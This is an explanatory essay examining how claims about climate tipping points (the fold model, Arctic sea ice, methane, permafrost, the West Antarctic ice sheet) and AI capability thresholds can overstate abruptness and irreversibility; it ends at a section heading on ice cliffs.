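# Overstated Abruptness in Climate Tipping-Point Claims and in AI Capability Thresholds

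## What a tipping point is, and what calling something a threshold claims

A tipping point is a critical level of some driver beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Climate scientists apply the term to large parts of the Earth system, which they call tipping elements. Examples include the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the ocean circulation that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. The outside driver, usually warming or carbon dioxide concentration, is called the forcing. People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence use similar language about abilities that "emerge" once a model is large enough, about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as people do), and about the danger levels in companies' safety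 policies. Researchers in both fields have argued that some of these descriptions imply more suddenness, permanence or certainty than the evidence supports. People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real threshold because someone overstated a different one.

The phrase "tipping point" comes from the study of segregated neighbourhoods. According to *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016), the political scientist Morton Grodzins used "tip point" in 1957 for the share of non-white residents above which a neighbourhood's white population fell rapidly to zero. Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller popularised the phrase, and Timothy Lenton and colleagues brought it into Earth system science in 2008 with *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*. Even mathematicians seem to have no agreed rigorous definition, according to *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems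 in low dimension* (2015).

Someone who calls a thing a tipping point, or a threshold, usually makes several claims at once:

1. A threshold exists. At some level of forcing the system's behaviour changes in kind, where the alternative is a response that simply grows along with the forcing.
2. Researchers know where the threshold lies, at least to within a useful range.
3. The change is abrupt, meaning fast compared with some yardstick. The yardstick might be the forcing, the system's own history or human planning, and the choice often decides the answer.
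4. The change is irreversible: returning the forcing to its earlier level does not undo it within some stated time.
5. The change is self-amplifying, so that a first change causes more change in the same direction.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. People group them together mostly because they all hold in one very simple equation.

### The fold model

The equation is

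dx/dt = x − x³ + F

where x is the state of the system on an arbitrary scale (the strength of a current, say, or the extent of a forest) and F is the forcing. The x term is a self-amplifying feedback: a value slightly above zero grows, and a value slightly below zero falls further. The −x³ term restrains that growth and outweighs it once x is large.

When F is zero, x stops changing at three values: −1, 0 and 1. A small displacement δ from any of them changes at the rate (1 − 3x²)δ. At −1 and 1 this equals −2δ, so the displacement shrinks and the state is stable. At 0 it equals +δ, so the displacement grows. The usual picture is a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them.

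The resting points satisfy F = x³ − x. If the system starts in the lower valley and F rises slowly, the lower stable state moves up from −1 and the ridge moves down from 0. They meet where 1 − 3x² = 0, at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577, when F = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Mathematicians call this meeting a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. A tiny further increase in F eliminates the lower valley, and x rises by about 1.73 to the only remaining resting point, at about 1.155.

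If F is lowered again after the jump, x stays in the upper valley until F reaches −0.385, then falls back to the lower one. Restoring F to zero, even promptly, therefore does not undo the jump. For every F between the two folds there are two stable states, and the system's history determines which one it occupies, a property called hysteresis.

In this model the threshold exists and we can calculate it as precisely as we like. The jump is abrupt compared with a slow forcing, it is irreversible unless F goes far below its starting value, and a feedback drives it. Someone thinking of this model can use "tipping point" to mean all five claims. The recovery rate is 2 when F is zero and falls to zero at the fold, so the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the fold. Researchers look for this "critical slowing down" in real data as a warning sign.

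The self-amplifying part is the easiest to misread, because a feedback can amplify a change without running away. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback strength by a loop gain g, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces in one round of the loop. If g is above 1, each round is larger than the last. If g is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total settles at 1/(1 − g) times the original push. The paper's example is Arctic sea ice, where 1 °C of regional warming removes about 2.5 million km² of ice and the darker surface then adds 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If that ratio held on every round, the initial 1 °C would grow to between 1.4 and 2 °C and stop there. This feedback is strong, but it doesn't produce a tipping point on its own.

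### Where real systems depart from the model

The fold model assumes that the forcing changes slowly and that nothing else disturbs the system. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) added two other ways a system can lose a stable state. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system out of that state. In rate-induced tipping, the forcing changes too quickly for the system to follow.

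Noise matters because the ridge gets lower well before the fold. In the potential for the equation above, −x²/2 + x⁴/4 − Fx, the ridge stands 0.25 above the valley floor when F is zero, but only about 0.025 above it when F is 0.3. A storm season or a run of dry years that would once have had no lasting effect can now push the system into the other valley, although the forcing has not reached its critical value. The timing of this noise-induced tipping depends on such fluctuations and is intrinsically unpredictable. Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points* reports that Gerrit Lohmann, a climate scientist at the Alfred Wegener Institute, prefers to talk of "critical ranges" for a similar reason.

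Rate-induced tipping needs a slightly richer model than the cubic equation. In that equation the lower state always lies below −0.577 and the ridge always above it, so a forcing that stays between the two folds cannot leave the system on the wrong side of the ridge, however fast it changes. Rate-induced tipping can happen if the valleys themselves shift as the forcing rises. Reyk Börner and Henk Dijkstra, two physicists at Utrecht University, ran such a model with its fold at F = 1 and raised the forcing only to 0.7. The system kept up with its moving valley when the rise took 200 time units, but tipped when it took 143. Because F rose to the same level both times, a critical level of F cannot explain why only the faster run tipped.

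Slow systems raise a different difficulty because they can tip long after crossing the threshold. In the cubic model, if F is held just 0.01 above the fold and x starts at −1, x needs more than 20 time units to get past the place where the lower state used to be. By comparison, a small disturbance at F = 0 fades with a time constant of half a unit. If F exceeds the fold by a quarter as much, the passage takes about twice as long. For an ice sheet, whose natural time unit is centuries or more, the delay can be very long. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, a review by Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026), states that there is no empirical technique for telling that a threshold has been crossed before the transition happens.

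Because of this delay, the system can still recover if the forcing comes back below the threshold soon enough. The old valley reappears while the system is still near it, and the system slides back. For global warming, Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, compared how many tipping elements would probably tip if warming settled permanently at some level with how many would if it stayed above 1.5 °C for only 100 years. At a peak of 2 °C, the count fell from between four and seven to between two and four. At a peak of 3 °C, it fell from between eight and eleven to about four. With less than 30 years above 1.5 °C and a peak below 2.5 °C, it might be possible to avoid tipping any of them.

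The square-root delay determines how long a system can exceed a threshold without tipping. Near a fold, the peak exceedance multiplied by the square of its duration is roughly constant along the boundary between tipping and recovery. Doubling the duration therefore cuts the tolerable peak to a quarter, while doubling the peak cuts the tolerable duration by only about 30%. The 2026 review by Ritchie and colleagues reverses this relationship in a worked example, where 100 years at 0.1 °C beyond a threshold carries the same risk as 25 years at 0.2 °C. The fold equation gives about 71 years for the second case, though large and long overshoots are dangerous under either relationship.

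There are better reasons to be careful with the overshoot results. Both papers assume that every element behaves like a fold, which nobody has established. The 2025 paper leaves out interactions between elements. The 2026 review also uses a lower threshold for warm-water coral reefs, which makes them virtually certain to tip even if warming settles at 1.5 °C, so avoiding all tipping is very unlikely. Where rate-induced tipping is possible, a fast overshoot can be worse than a slow one. And returning from a peak of 3 °C to 1.5 °C within a century would need carbon removal on a scale not considered feasible in the review. The results still support the modest conclusion that passing a critical temperature does not by itself commit a slow system to collapse, which is important when reading headlines.

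### What the official definitions require

The 2008 definition by Lenton and colleagues is the most formal. It covers parts of the Earth system at least about 1,000 km across. The influences on such a part must combine into a single control, and that control must have a critical value from which a small perturbation leads to a qualitative change in some crucial feature after an observation time. ENN's *Tipping Points In Earth System, Not Always Smooth*, which gives the definition in plain words, calls it deliberately broad. Ecologists and social scientists had treated a rapid shift as part of the meaning, but this definition also allows slow changes if the observation time is long enough.

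Its weakness is that it assumes a single control. The stability of the Amazon rainforest depends on temperature, rainfall, the length of the dry season and the extent of deforestation, and Abrams and colleagues point out that the critical level of each changes with the others. The same forest might survive 50% deforestation under one climate and collapse at 20% under another. The threshold is therefore a surface across several variables, and a single published number is a slice through it that holds only under the assumed background conditions.

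The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a tipping point more loosely in its Sixth Assessment Report, as a "critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly" (quoted in Börner and Dijkstra, *To tip or not to tip*, 2026). Read strictly, this definition requires a threshold and a reorganisation, but "often" and "and/or" make abruptness and irreversibility optional. Readers tend to notice these two alarming qualities and overlook that they are optional.

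The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* shifts the emphasis to feedback. Under its definition, a system tips when it passes a threshold after which a change in one part of it sustains itself, so that the change continues under its own feedbacks even if the forcing stops rising. The previous edition, *Global Tipping Points* (2023), added that the change is frequently abrupt and often irreversible, but explicitly included non-abrupt and reversible tipping points. The 2025 report is not quite consistent, because its section on social and technological change, *Positive tipping points* by Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025), describes self-propelling change to an alternative stable state. That condition is stricter and closer to the fold model.

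| Definition | Threshold | Abrupt | Irreversible | Self-amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenton and colleagues, 2008 | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment Report | Required | "Often" | "Often" | Not required |
| Global Tipping Points reports | Required | Frequently | Often | Required, as self-perpetuating change |
| Abrams and colleagues | Required | Only relative to the system's own pace | Required as persistence, which comes in degrees | Required |
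| Börner and Dijkstra | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the new state must persist | Required |

None of them requires knowing where the threshold lies. A scientist can correctly call something a tipping element and have almost no idea at what temperature it would tip.

### A definition without abruptness or irreversibility

Börner and Dijkstra think existing definitions have allowed "tipping point" to mean two different things. The term once meant a threshold, either a level of forcing or a state of the system, but many authors now use it for an event, the transition itself. Saying that a system "has passed its tipping point" can therefore mean that the forcing is above a critical value but little has happened yet, or that a collapse is under way. These situations are very different because of the delays and overshoots described above.

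They also drop abruptness as a criterion because there is no agreed standard for judging it. The *Global Tipping Points Report* compares the change with the forcing, the IPCC compares it with the system's usual pace in the past, and Lenton and colleagues compare it with a timescale that matters to policy. Ice sheets are now losing mass quickly compared with glacial history, slowly compared with present-day forcing, and almost imperceptibly to most people. Abrupt change also doesn't always involve tipping, since a sudden change in the forcing can produce a sudden response in a system with no tipping point.

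Apparent irreversibility can also occur without a tipping point. A linear system cannot tip, but it can lag behind its forcing if it has enough inertia. If the forcing rises and then falls quickly, the system will be in a different state on the way down than it was at the same level of forcing on the way up, which looks just like hysteresis. A proper test requires reversing the forcing and waiting for the system to catch up, which is seldom possible with the real climate.

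What remains is feedback and persistence. For Börner and Dijkstra, a system tips when it responds out of proportion to whatever drives it, because a feedback amplifies the change, and then settles into a different regime. They also offer a test for this. The idea is to ask whether a dull model could explain the record. In its simplest form the dull model, or null model, is

m dx/dt = −(x − x\*) + βF(t)

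where x\* is a reference state, β is the sensitivity to forcing and m is inertia. The system just drifts, with a lag, towards a level proportional to the forcing. The analyst fits this model to the data and tracks the residual, the gap between what the model predicts and what the system did. For the event to count as tipping, the null model must work before the transition, fail persistently afterwards, and work again once the analyst gives it a new reference state. The new regime has to last at least as long as the transition took. Finally, the analyst has to attribute the departure to a positive feedback acting on the right timescale. In their toy model the test separated tipping from non-tipping runs for fast and slow folds, noise, rate and overshoot alike.

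Börner and Dijkstra also applied the test to simulations of the Atlantic overturning circulation. One null model flagged a run as tipping when it clearly had not tipped, so they replaced it with another that gave the right answer. An anonymous referee in the public review of *To tip or not to tip* (2026) asked whether the test can classify a run whose status is unknown if the analyst must know which runs tipped in order to choose the null model. The referee also found the persistence rule arbitrary, since five or ten quiet years after a ten-year transition prove little, and asked how anyone would establish the feedback in a system too complex to map. These objections apply to the test as first posted in June 2026, and a peer-reviewed revision has since followed. The posted version is a disciplined way to describe a transition, but it gives no warning of one, and Börner and Dijkstra themselves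 write that it can identify tipping only in retrospect.

The definition is more useful than the test, at least for judging public claims. Under the definition, a tipping event can be slow or reversible, so anyone who wants to call one "sudden" or "permanent" must say so separately and give evidence. The drawback is that most listeners will hear much more alarm in the word than the definition supports.

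Börner and Dijkstra make their proposal because they fear that the concept of tipping points will lose influence through loose application, as catastrophe theory did. In the 1970s, René Thom's theory, a mathematical account of how smooth causes produce sudden jumps, spread from biology to economics, psychology and linguistics. The mathematics was sound, but critics showed that many of the applications lacked justification and predicted nothing, and the theory lost its influence outside mathematics. Robert Kopp and colleagues have made a similar case against overusing the concept of tipping points.

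### The main list of thresholds

Most of the temperatures in news reports about tipping points trace back to one assessment, *Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, which David Armstrong McKay and colleagues published in *Science* in 2022. They drew together studies of past climates, observations and model simulations, and settled on a list of elements, some with global effects and some regional. For each element they judged a low, a central and a high estimate of the global warming at which it would tip, along with a range for how long the change would take. The 2026 review by Ritchie and colleagues gives the values with later revisions, including these:

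| Element | Threshold in °C of global warming: central (low to high) | Time for the change in years: central (low to high) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | 10 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8 to 3.0) | 10,000 (1,000 to 15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0 to 3.0) | 2,000 (500 to 13,000) |
| Land permafrost | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.3) | 200 (100 to 300) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) | 100 (50 to 200) |
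| AMOC | 4.0 (1.4 to 8.0) | 50 (15 to 300) |

The ranges are more informative than the central figures. The range is half a degree wide for coral reefs but 6.6 degrees wide for the AMOC, from about today's warming to a level far above any government's plans. The timescales matter as much, because "tipping" can mean a change over a decade for a reef or over ten millennia for Greenland.

The low, central and high figures are judgements about a mixed literature and have no probabilities attached. To turn them into counts of tipped elements, Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox assumed that they mark the 5%, 50% and 95% points of a distribution and fitted a skewed bell curve through them. This is reasonable, but a statement such as "between four and seven elements at 2 °C" depends on that assumption. Ritchie and colleagues also caution that some thresholds may come from simulations in which the climate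 was still changing, while their calculation treats every threshold as an equilibrium value.

### The measures used in AI

In AI, the driver on the horizontal axis is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Better algorithms let later models reach the same result with fewer operations, so forecasters also use effective compute, which adjusts for that improvement to put models from different years on one scale. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at nine tenths, the loss would be 0.11. Loss generally falls smoothly as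 compute rises. Few people care about loss for its own sake, so developers also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as the share of sums a model gets exactly right. The same series of models can show a smooth curve of loss and a sudden rise in a benchmark score.

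## Arctic sea ice and permafrost: two proposed tipping elements that were later downgraded

Summer sea ice in the Arctic was the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, and most of them no longer think it is one. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) give this history in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* and add that reviews of tipping points still often list sea ice. Permafrost, ground that stays frozen from one year to the next, is also less widely accepted as a tipping point than it was, though scientists still debate it. Nobody seriously disputes that both involve a self-amplifying feedback, but scientists disagree about whether the feedback is strong enough to drive the change by itself.

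### The argument for a runaway, and the forecasts

Ice reflects most of the sunlight that reaches it, while open water absorbs most of it. When ice retreats, the exposed water warms and melts more ice. This is called the ice-albedo feedback, where albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects.

Eisenman and Wettlaufer (2008), in *Nonlinear threshold behavior during the loss of Arctic sea ice*, set out the simplest argument for a threshold before testing it. If we ignore the seasons, the Arctic Ocean might have two stable states in the same climate. It could be covered with ice and reflect enough sunlight to stay frozen, or be free of ice and absorb enough to stay warm. This is the fold model again, with partial ice cover as the unstable state between the two stable ones. Enough warming would eliminate the ice-covered state, and because of hysteresis the ocean would refreeze only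 in a much colder climate.

For a while the satellite record seemed to fit the idea of a tipping point. September ice set a record low in 2007 and another in 2012, when it shrank to 3.41 million km² (CleanTechnica, 2025). Scientists usually call the Arctic "ice-free" once less than 1 million km² remains. In September 2012 Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge ocean physicist who had spent years studying ice thickness, forecast the "final collapse" of summer ice within four years and possibly by 2015 (Common Dreams, *Arctic Sea Ice Will Reach 'Final Collapse' Within Four Years*, 2012). He later moved the date to 2017 or 2018 in a Guardian article, which several climate scientists criticised in Science Feedback's *Arctic will be ice free in summer next year*.

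A few others also expected an ice-free summer soon, but Carbon Brief's *Could Arctic summers be sea ice free in three years time* describes this as a minority view, and most projections put such a summer decades away. In 2016 Wadhams told the Guardian that most people expected a record low that summer, but Climate Lab Book (2016) checked a collection of forecasts from 40 international groups and found that none predicted one.

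The 2012 record low for Arctic sea ice extent still stands. This year's minimum of 4.60 million km² tied for tenth lowest (NSIDC, *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest*, 2026) and was more than four times the ice-free level.

### Why thin ice resists

Eisenman and Wettlaufer put the seasons back in. Their model follows the heat stored in the surface of the ocean through the year, with negative values standing for ice and positive values for warm open water. In winter, heat escapes upward through the ice at a rate of

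k ΔT / h

where h is the thickness of the ice, ΔT is the temperature difference between its top and bottom, and k is its conductivity, about 2 watts per metre per degree. Suppose the top is 20 degrees colder than the bottom. Ice 2 metres thick then passes 20 watts per square metre and thickens by about half a centimetre a day. Ice half a metre thick passes 80 watts and thickens by more than 2 centimetres a day. (The top of thin ice is usually somewhat warmer, which narrows the gap.) Thin ice has no comparable disadvantage in summer, because a melting surface sits at the freezing point whatever the thickness beneath it. A summer of heavy melting is therefore followed by a winter of fast regrowth.

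Eisenman and Wettlaufer first ran the model with the albedo feedback but without the effect of ice thickness. No state with ice in winter and open water in summer was stable, and the ocean jumped straight from year-round ice to none. When they restored the thickness effect, ice remained all year under 15 watts per square metre of extra surface heating, varying between 0.9 and 2.2 metres thick. At 20 watts the September ice disappeared smoothly. At 23 watts the remaining winter ice vanished abruptly and irreversibly. Changing the model's settings changed these values but not the order of events.

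The ice-albedo feedback is about equally strong in the loss of summer ice and the loss of winter ice. The ice reaches its yearly minimum in September and its maximum around March, and the Arctic receives similar amounts of sunlight at both times. People had often assumed that summer ice would be more vulnerable because the feedback depends on sunlight. The two transitions differ in how much of the year the ocean still has ice to stabilise it.

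The model treats the Arctic as a single column and leaves out changes in clouds, winds and ocean currents, any of which might add a threshold or make one less sharp. More elaborate climate models give some reassurance. Eisenman and Wettlaufer cite two that lost their ice year-round after carbon dioxide quadrupled. September ice disappeared gradually in both, and March ice later disappeared abruptly in one.

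### Removing all the ice at once

Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, tried a more extreme test on a global climate model. On 1 July of a simulated year, they turned all the sea ice in the northern hemisphere into seawater, then let the model run. They chose that date to maximise the effect, because the ocean would have refrozen immediately if they had removed the ice earlier and would have absorbed less summer sunlight if they had removed it later. They ran the experiment three times for each of five periods, centred on 1980, 2000, 2020, 2040 and 2060.

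The ocean stayed open for months, and little ice formed before November. In the runs around 2020, the top 12 metres of water warmed by 2.7 °C in the first summer, and in November the air was almost 11 °C warmer than normal. The Arctic then lost the extra heat because warmer air there draws in less heat from the south and radiates more to space. The drop in heat from the south was nearly twice as large as the increase in radiation to space. September ice extent returned to its usual range in the fifth year for the 1980 runs, the fourth year for 2000, and the second year for 2020 and 2040.

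The quicker recovery in later decades is less reassuring than it sounds, because by then there was less ice to restore. In the same model without any interference, continued warming typically left the Arctic Ocean ice-free at the end of summer from 2070 onwards. The experiment is good evidence, within one fairly coarse model, that a single disastrous summer would not make the loss of the ice permanent, although sustained warming would still remove it.

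The observed record supports the same conclusion. *The Trajectory Towards a Seasonally Ice-Free Arctic Ocean* (Notz and Stroeve, 2018) reports that successive year-to-year changes in summer ice have a correlation of about −0.5, so a big loss tends to precede a partial recovery. We would expect this value if each summer's ice varied independently around a trend. Let e(t) be the deviation from the trend in year t, with variance σ². Apart from the trend, the change from one year to the next is e(t) − e(t−1), which has variance 2σ². Two successive changes share one term with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ² and their correlation is −σ²/(2σ²) = −½. If low ice in one summer reduced the ice in the next, the correlation would be higher.

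### A nearly straight line

If summer ice were approaching a fold, each additional tonne of carbon dioxide should remove more ice than the last. Dirk Notz and Julienne Stroeve looked for this in a 2016 paper in *Science* by plotting the 30-year average of September ice area against cumulative human carbon dioxide emissions. They got a nearly straight line. Between 1953 and 2015, each tonne emitted was associated with the loss of 3 ± 0.3 square metres of ice.

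They also offered an explanation for the straightness. At the edge of the ice, incoming heat has to balance outgoing heat. More carbon dioxide sends more infrared radiation down to the surface, and the edge retreats north until weaker sunlight makes up the difference:

(1 − α) ΔS = −ΔR

Here α is the albedo, S is the sunlight at the ice edge and R is the other incoming heat, mostly infrared. On a sphere, the area north of a given latitude shrinks almost in proportion to the yearly sunlight at that latitude, so the area lost is proportional to ΔR. ΔR rises almost linearly with total emissions. Each extra unit of carbon dioxide in the air warms less than the one before, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, and the two effects roughly cancel.

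At a loss of 3 square metres of ice per tonne of CO₂, emitting another 1,000 billion tonnes would remove 3 million km² and leave September ice-free on average. In their 2018 review, Notz and Stroeve lowered the figure to about 800 billion tonnes, with a range of 500 to 1,100 billion because of natural variability. The world has emitted roughly 300 billion tonnes since then.

A 30-year average would smooth over a jump lasting only a few years, so the straight line does not rule out short steps. *The step-like evolution of Arctic open water* fits the satellite record with sudden shifts around the turn of the century and in 2007, and raises the possibility that the ice has already passed critical points. The best evidence for a step comes from ice thickness. In *Regime shift in Arctic Ocean sea ice thickness*, Sumata, de Steur and colleagues (2023) monitored ice leaving the Arctic through the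 Fram Strait, between Greenland and Svalbard, and found that the share of thick, deformed ice fell by half in 2007 and had not recovered. They attribute this to ice having less time to pile up and thicken before it drifts out of the Arctic. The change was abrupt and lasting, but their explanation does not depend on a runaway ice-albedo feedback.

### Twenty years of slower loss

Arctic sea ice loss has slowed more recently. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found that September extent declined by only 0.29 or 0.35 million km² per decade between 2005 and 2024, depending on the dataset. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and the fastest 20-year decline on record, from 1993 to 2012, was four to five times as steep.

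At 3 square metres of ice lost per tonne of CO2, twenty years of emissions at 35 to 40 billion tonnes a year should have removed 2.1 to 2.4 million km², but the measured trends add up to only 0.6 or 0.7 million. *Dramatic slowdown in melting of Arctic sea ice surprises scientists*, published on e-mc2.gr, reports that Stroeve's own estimate for 1979 to 2024 is now about 2.5 square metres per tonne. The linear relation is useful for long averages, but it greatly overestimates the melting of the past two decades.

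Natural variability is the most likely reason for the pause in Arctic sea ice loss. England and colleagues searched large sets of climate simulations and found a pause at least this pronounced in nearly 20% of runs, though the share ranged from zero to about 40% across models. In more than 85% of the models, human influence alone would have caused a faster decline than satellites recorded. Several other studies attribute at least half of the steep loss in the 2000s to natural variability, so the forecasters of 2012 had probably extrapolated from a period of unusually fast loss. England and colleagues write that those forecasts now look "overly alarmist".

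The pause in sea ice loss is hard to reconcile with a runaway decline that began in 2007 or 2012, because such a decline should have sped up. England and colleagues think the ice would probably have expanded over these years without human influence, so the pause doesn't show that warming has stopped affecting the ice. In their simulations, the pause has about an even chance of lasting another five years and a one-in-four chance of lasting ten. When such pauses end, the ice tends to decline for a while faster than its long-term rate.

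The pause in sea-ice loss may already be over in winter. *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* (Chan, Silvano and Josey, 2026) reports that average extent in February and March dropped by 0.93 million km² between 2024 and 2025, the largest one-year fall on record for that season. With 2026 included, the 20-year winter decline is statistically significant again. *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) still finds no significant trend in September extent since 2007.

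### Winter ice may have a threshold

Other climate models give some support to the abrupt loss at 23 watts in Eisenman and Wettlaufer's model. Many of them lose winter ice faster once the summer ice is nearly gone, according to Notz and Stroeve's review. This may be partly because ice that melts completely every summer regrows as a thin, fairly even sheet, so a little more warming can stop most of it from forming at about the same time. Such a loss would be abrupt compared with the warming, but it would need no runaway feedback and could be reversible.

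The 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues lists winter sea ice as a tipping element, with a central threshold of 6.3 °C of global warming and a range of 4.5 to 8.7 °C. The downgrade therefore applies to summer ice, which most of the public forecasts were about.

### The 50-gigatonne methane scenario

Wadhams also co-wrote the best-known warning about Arctic methane, *Vast costs of Arctic change*, a 2013 commentary in *Nature* with Gail Whiteman and Chris Hope. They assumed that retreating sea ice would let the shallow East Siberian Sea warm and thaw the seabed, releasing 50 billion tonnes of methane between 2015 and 2025, and estimated that this would cost the world $60 trillion. They took the claim that such a release could happen from Natalia Shakhova and colleagues, who had measured methane bubbling up from the seabed there.

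Other Arctic researchers objected mainly to the speed. Much of the methane probably sits in hydrates, ice-like solids that trap gas at low temperature and high pressure. Under such a shallow sea, hydrates are generally stable only some 200 metres or more below the seabed. Heat takes roughly L²/κ to diffuse through a layer of thickness L, where κ, the thermal diffusivity, is about one millionth of a square metre per second for sediment. For 200 metres, that is about 1,300 years, not counting the extra time needed to melt ice along the way.

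Shakhova's group argued that gas could escape much sooner through channels that had already thawed. This is possible in places, but the scenario required 5 billion tonnes of methane a year, about 300 times the 17 million tonnes a year that the group itself estimated for the shelf. Five billion tonnes is about as much methane as the whole atmosphere holds, so a release on that scale would have been obvious, but atmospheric methane rose by only roughly 5% over the decade in question.

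In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC judged it very unlikely (less than 10% probability) that hydrates will detectably change the path of methane emissions this century. This does not rule out a slow leak over many centuries.

### Permafrost on land

The better-supported concern is permafrost on land, which holds roughly twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. When it thaws, microbes break down old plant matter and release carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more warming and more thaw.

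The IPCC report estimates that by 2100 thawing permafrost will release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide for each degree of global warming, with a range of 3 to 41 billion, plus a smaller contribution from methane. Eighteen billion tonnes of carbon makes 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is less than two years of human emissions at the current rate. The report's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. So for each degree of warming, carbon dioxide from permafrost adds about 0.03 °C, or 0.07 °C at the top of the range. In the terms of Abrams and colleagues, that is a loop gain of 0.03 to 0.07, and a runaway needs a gain of 1. Methane and releases after 2100 would add to the gain, but they would have to raise the top figure more than tenfold to cause a runaway. As with summer sea ice, the feedback is real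 and makes warming worse, but that isn't enough to establish a runaway.

Individual landscapes can still change suddenly. When ice-rich ground thaws, its surface sinks or slides, and water that collects in the hollows carries heat deeper. In *No respite from permafrost-thaw impacts*, Nitzbon, Schneider von Deimling and colleagues (2024) accept that such feedbacks cause rapid thaw and irreversible loss of ground ice locally and regionally. But they conclude that total thaw across the Arctic increases almost in proportion to warming, with no global temperature at which it becomes self-perpetuating.

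These findings are compatible because different places thaw at different temperatures. If 1,000 hillsides each collapsed suddenly at their own threshold, and those thresholds were spread evenly between 1 and 5 °C of warming, the number of collapsed hillsides would rise by 250 per degree. The total would jump only if many thresholds clustered around one temperature, or if thaw in one region set off thaw in the next.

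Some researchers do not accept the downgrade. Nitzbon himself, quoted in Radio Canada International's *Permafrost thaw impacts are wide, but not climate tipping point*, says permafrost's status as a global tipping element is controversial among researchers. Victor Brovkin and colleagues still classed it as a tipping element in 2025, as did Ritchie and colleagues in their 2026 review. Börner and Dijkstra connect the disputes over permafrost and sea ice to a wider disagreement about whether a nonlinear but reversible change should count as tipping.

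Whether permafrost counts as a tipping element probably depends more on scale than on reversibility. Thaw can sustain itself locally, and decomposed old carbon and drained ground ice will not return on any timescale useful to people. A definition based on self-perpetuating change therefore fits many individual landscapes. But the 2008 definition by Lenton and colleagues covers only very large systems, and if Nitzbon and colleagues are right, the Arctic's permafrost as a whole has no critical value.

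The damage from permafrost thaw and sea ice loss can be large even without a tipping point. Nitzbon and colleagues argue that permafrost has no safety margin, because each increment of warming exposes more land to thaw. A tipping point at 1.5 °C, by contrast, would suggest that permafrost was fairly safe at 1.4 °C. The Alfred Wegener Institute (AWI) concluded in a press release that the sooner people reach net-zero emissions, the more permafrost regions will survive. Summer sea ice has already declined a long way without tipping. Notz and Stroeve estimated in 2018 that its area and thickness had each fallen by about half within a few decades, leaving roughly a quarter of the original volume.

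## The West Antarctic ice sheet: loss that may be irreversible but is not sudden

The West Antarctic ice sheet is a stronger candidate for a tipping point than summer sea ice or permafrost, because its main feedback may be strong enough to keep the ice retreating for centuries even if warming stops. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sheet holds enough ice to raise global sea level by 5.3 metres. But people have tended to overstate how fast it could be lost. Journalists often call one of its outlets, Thwaites Glacier, the "Doomsday Glacier", yet even in the best-known worst-case projection, the sheet takes about 250 years to disappear.

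### How the ice can retreat by itself

Most of the sheet rests on rock hundreds or thousands of metres below sea level. The ice spreads outward under its own weight until the water is deep enough to float it. The place where it lifts off the bed is called the grounding line. Beyond that line it continues as a floating ice shelf, which presses against the sides of bays and catches on shallow parts of the seabed, and so holds back the glacier behind it. Retreat can then sustain itself in four steps, which glaciologists call marine ice-sheet instability:

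1. Warm ocean water thins the shelf from below. The shelf resists the glacier less, and the glacier speeds up and thins.
2. Thinner ice near the grounding line floats off the bed, so the grounding line moves inland.
3. Under much of West Antarctica the bed slopes down towards the interior, so the grounding line is now in deeper water. Ice floats once the water is about nine-tenths as deep as the ice is thick, which means that the ice at the new grounding line is thicker than at the old one.
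4. Thicker ice flows out faster. The glacier loses more than snowfall replaces, it thins further, and the grounding line moves inland again.

The fourth step has a large effect. In the standard theory, which the mathematician Christian Schoof published in 2007, the outflow from a glacier with no ice shelf to restrain it grows with roughly the 4.75th power of the ice thickness at the grounding line. A 10% increase in thickness therefore raises the outflow by almost 60%. Where the bed rises inland, the same relation halts a retreat, because the grounding line moves into shallower water and the outflow drops. A new ice shelf can also halt the retreat if it grows thick enough to hold back the glacier.

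None of these steps has to be quick. Sun and Gudmundsson cite a comparison of ice-sheet models in which researchers removed every Antarctic ice shelf and kept them from regrowing, a far more extreme change than warming could cause. In the models, the glaciers flowing into the Amundsen Sea, including Thwaites, added at most about a metre to sea level over 500 years.

### Ice cliffs

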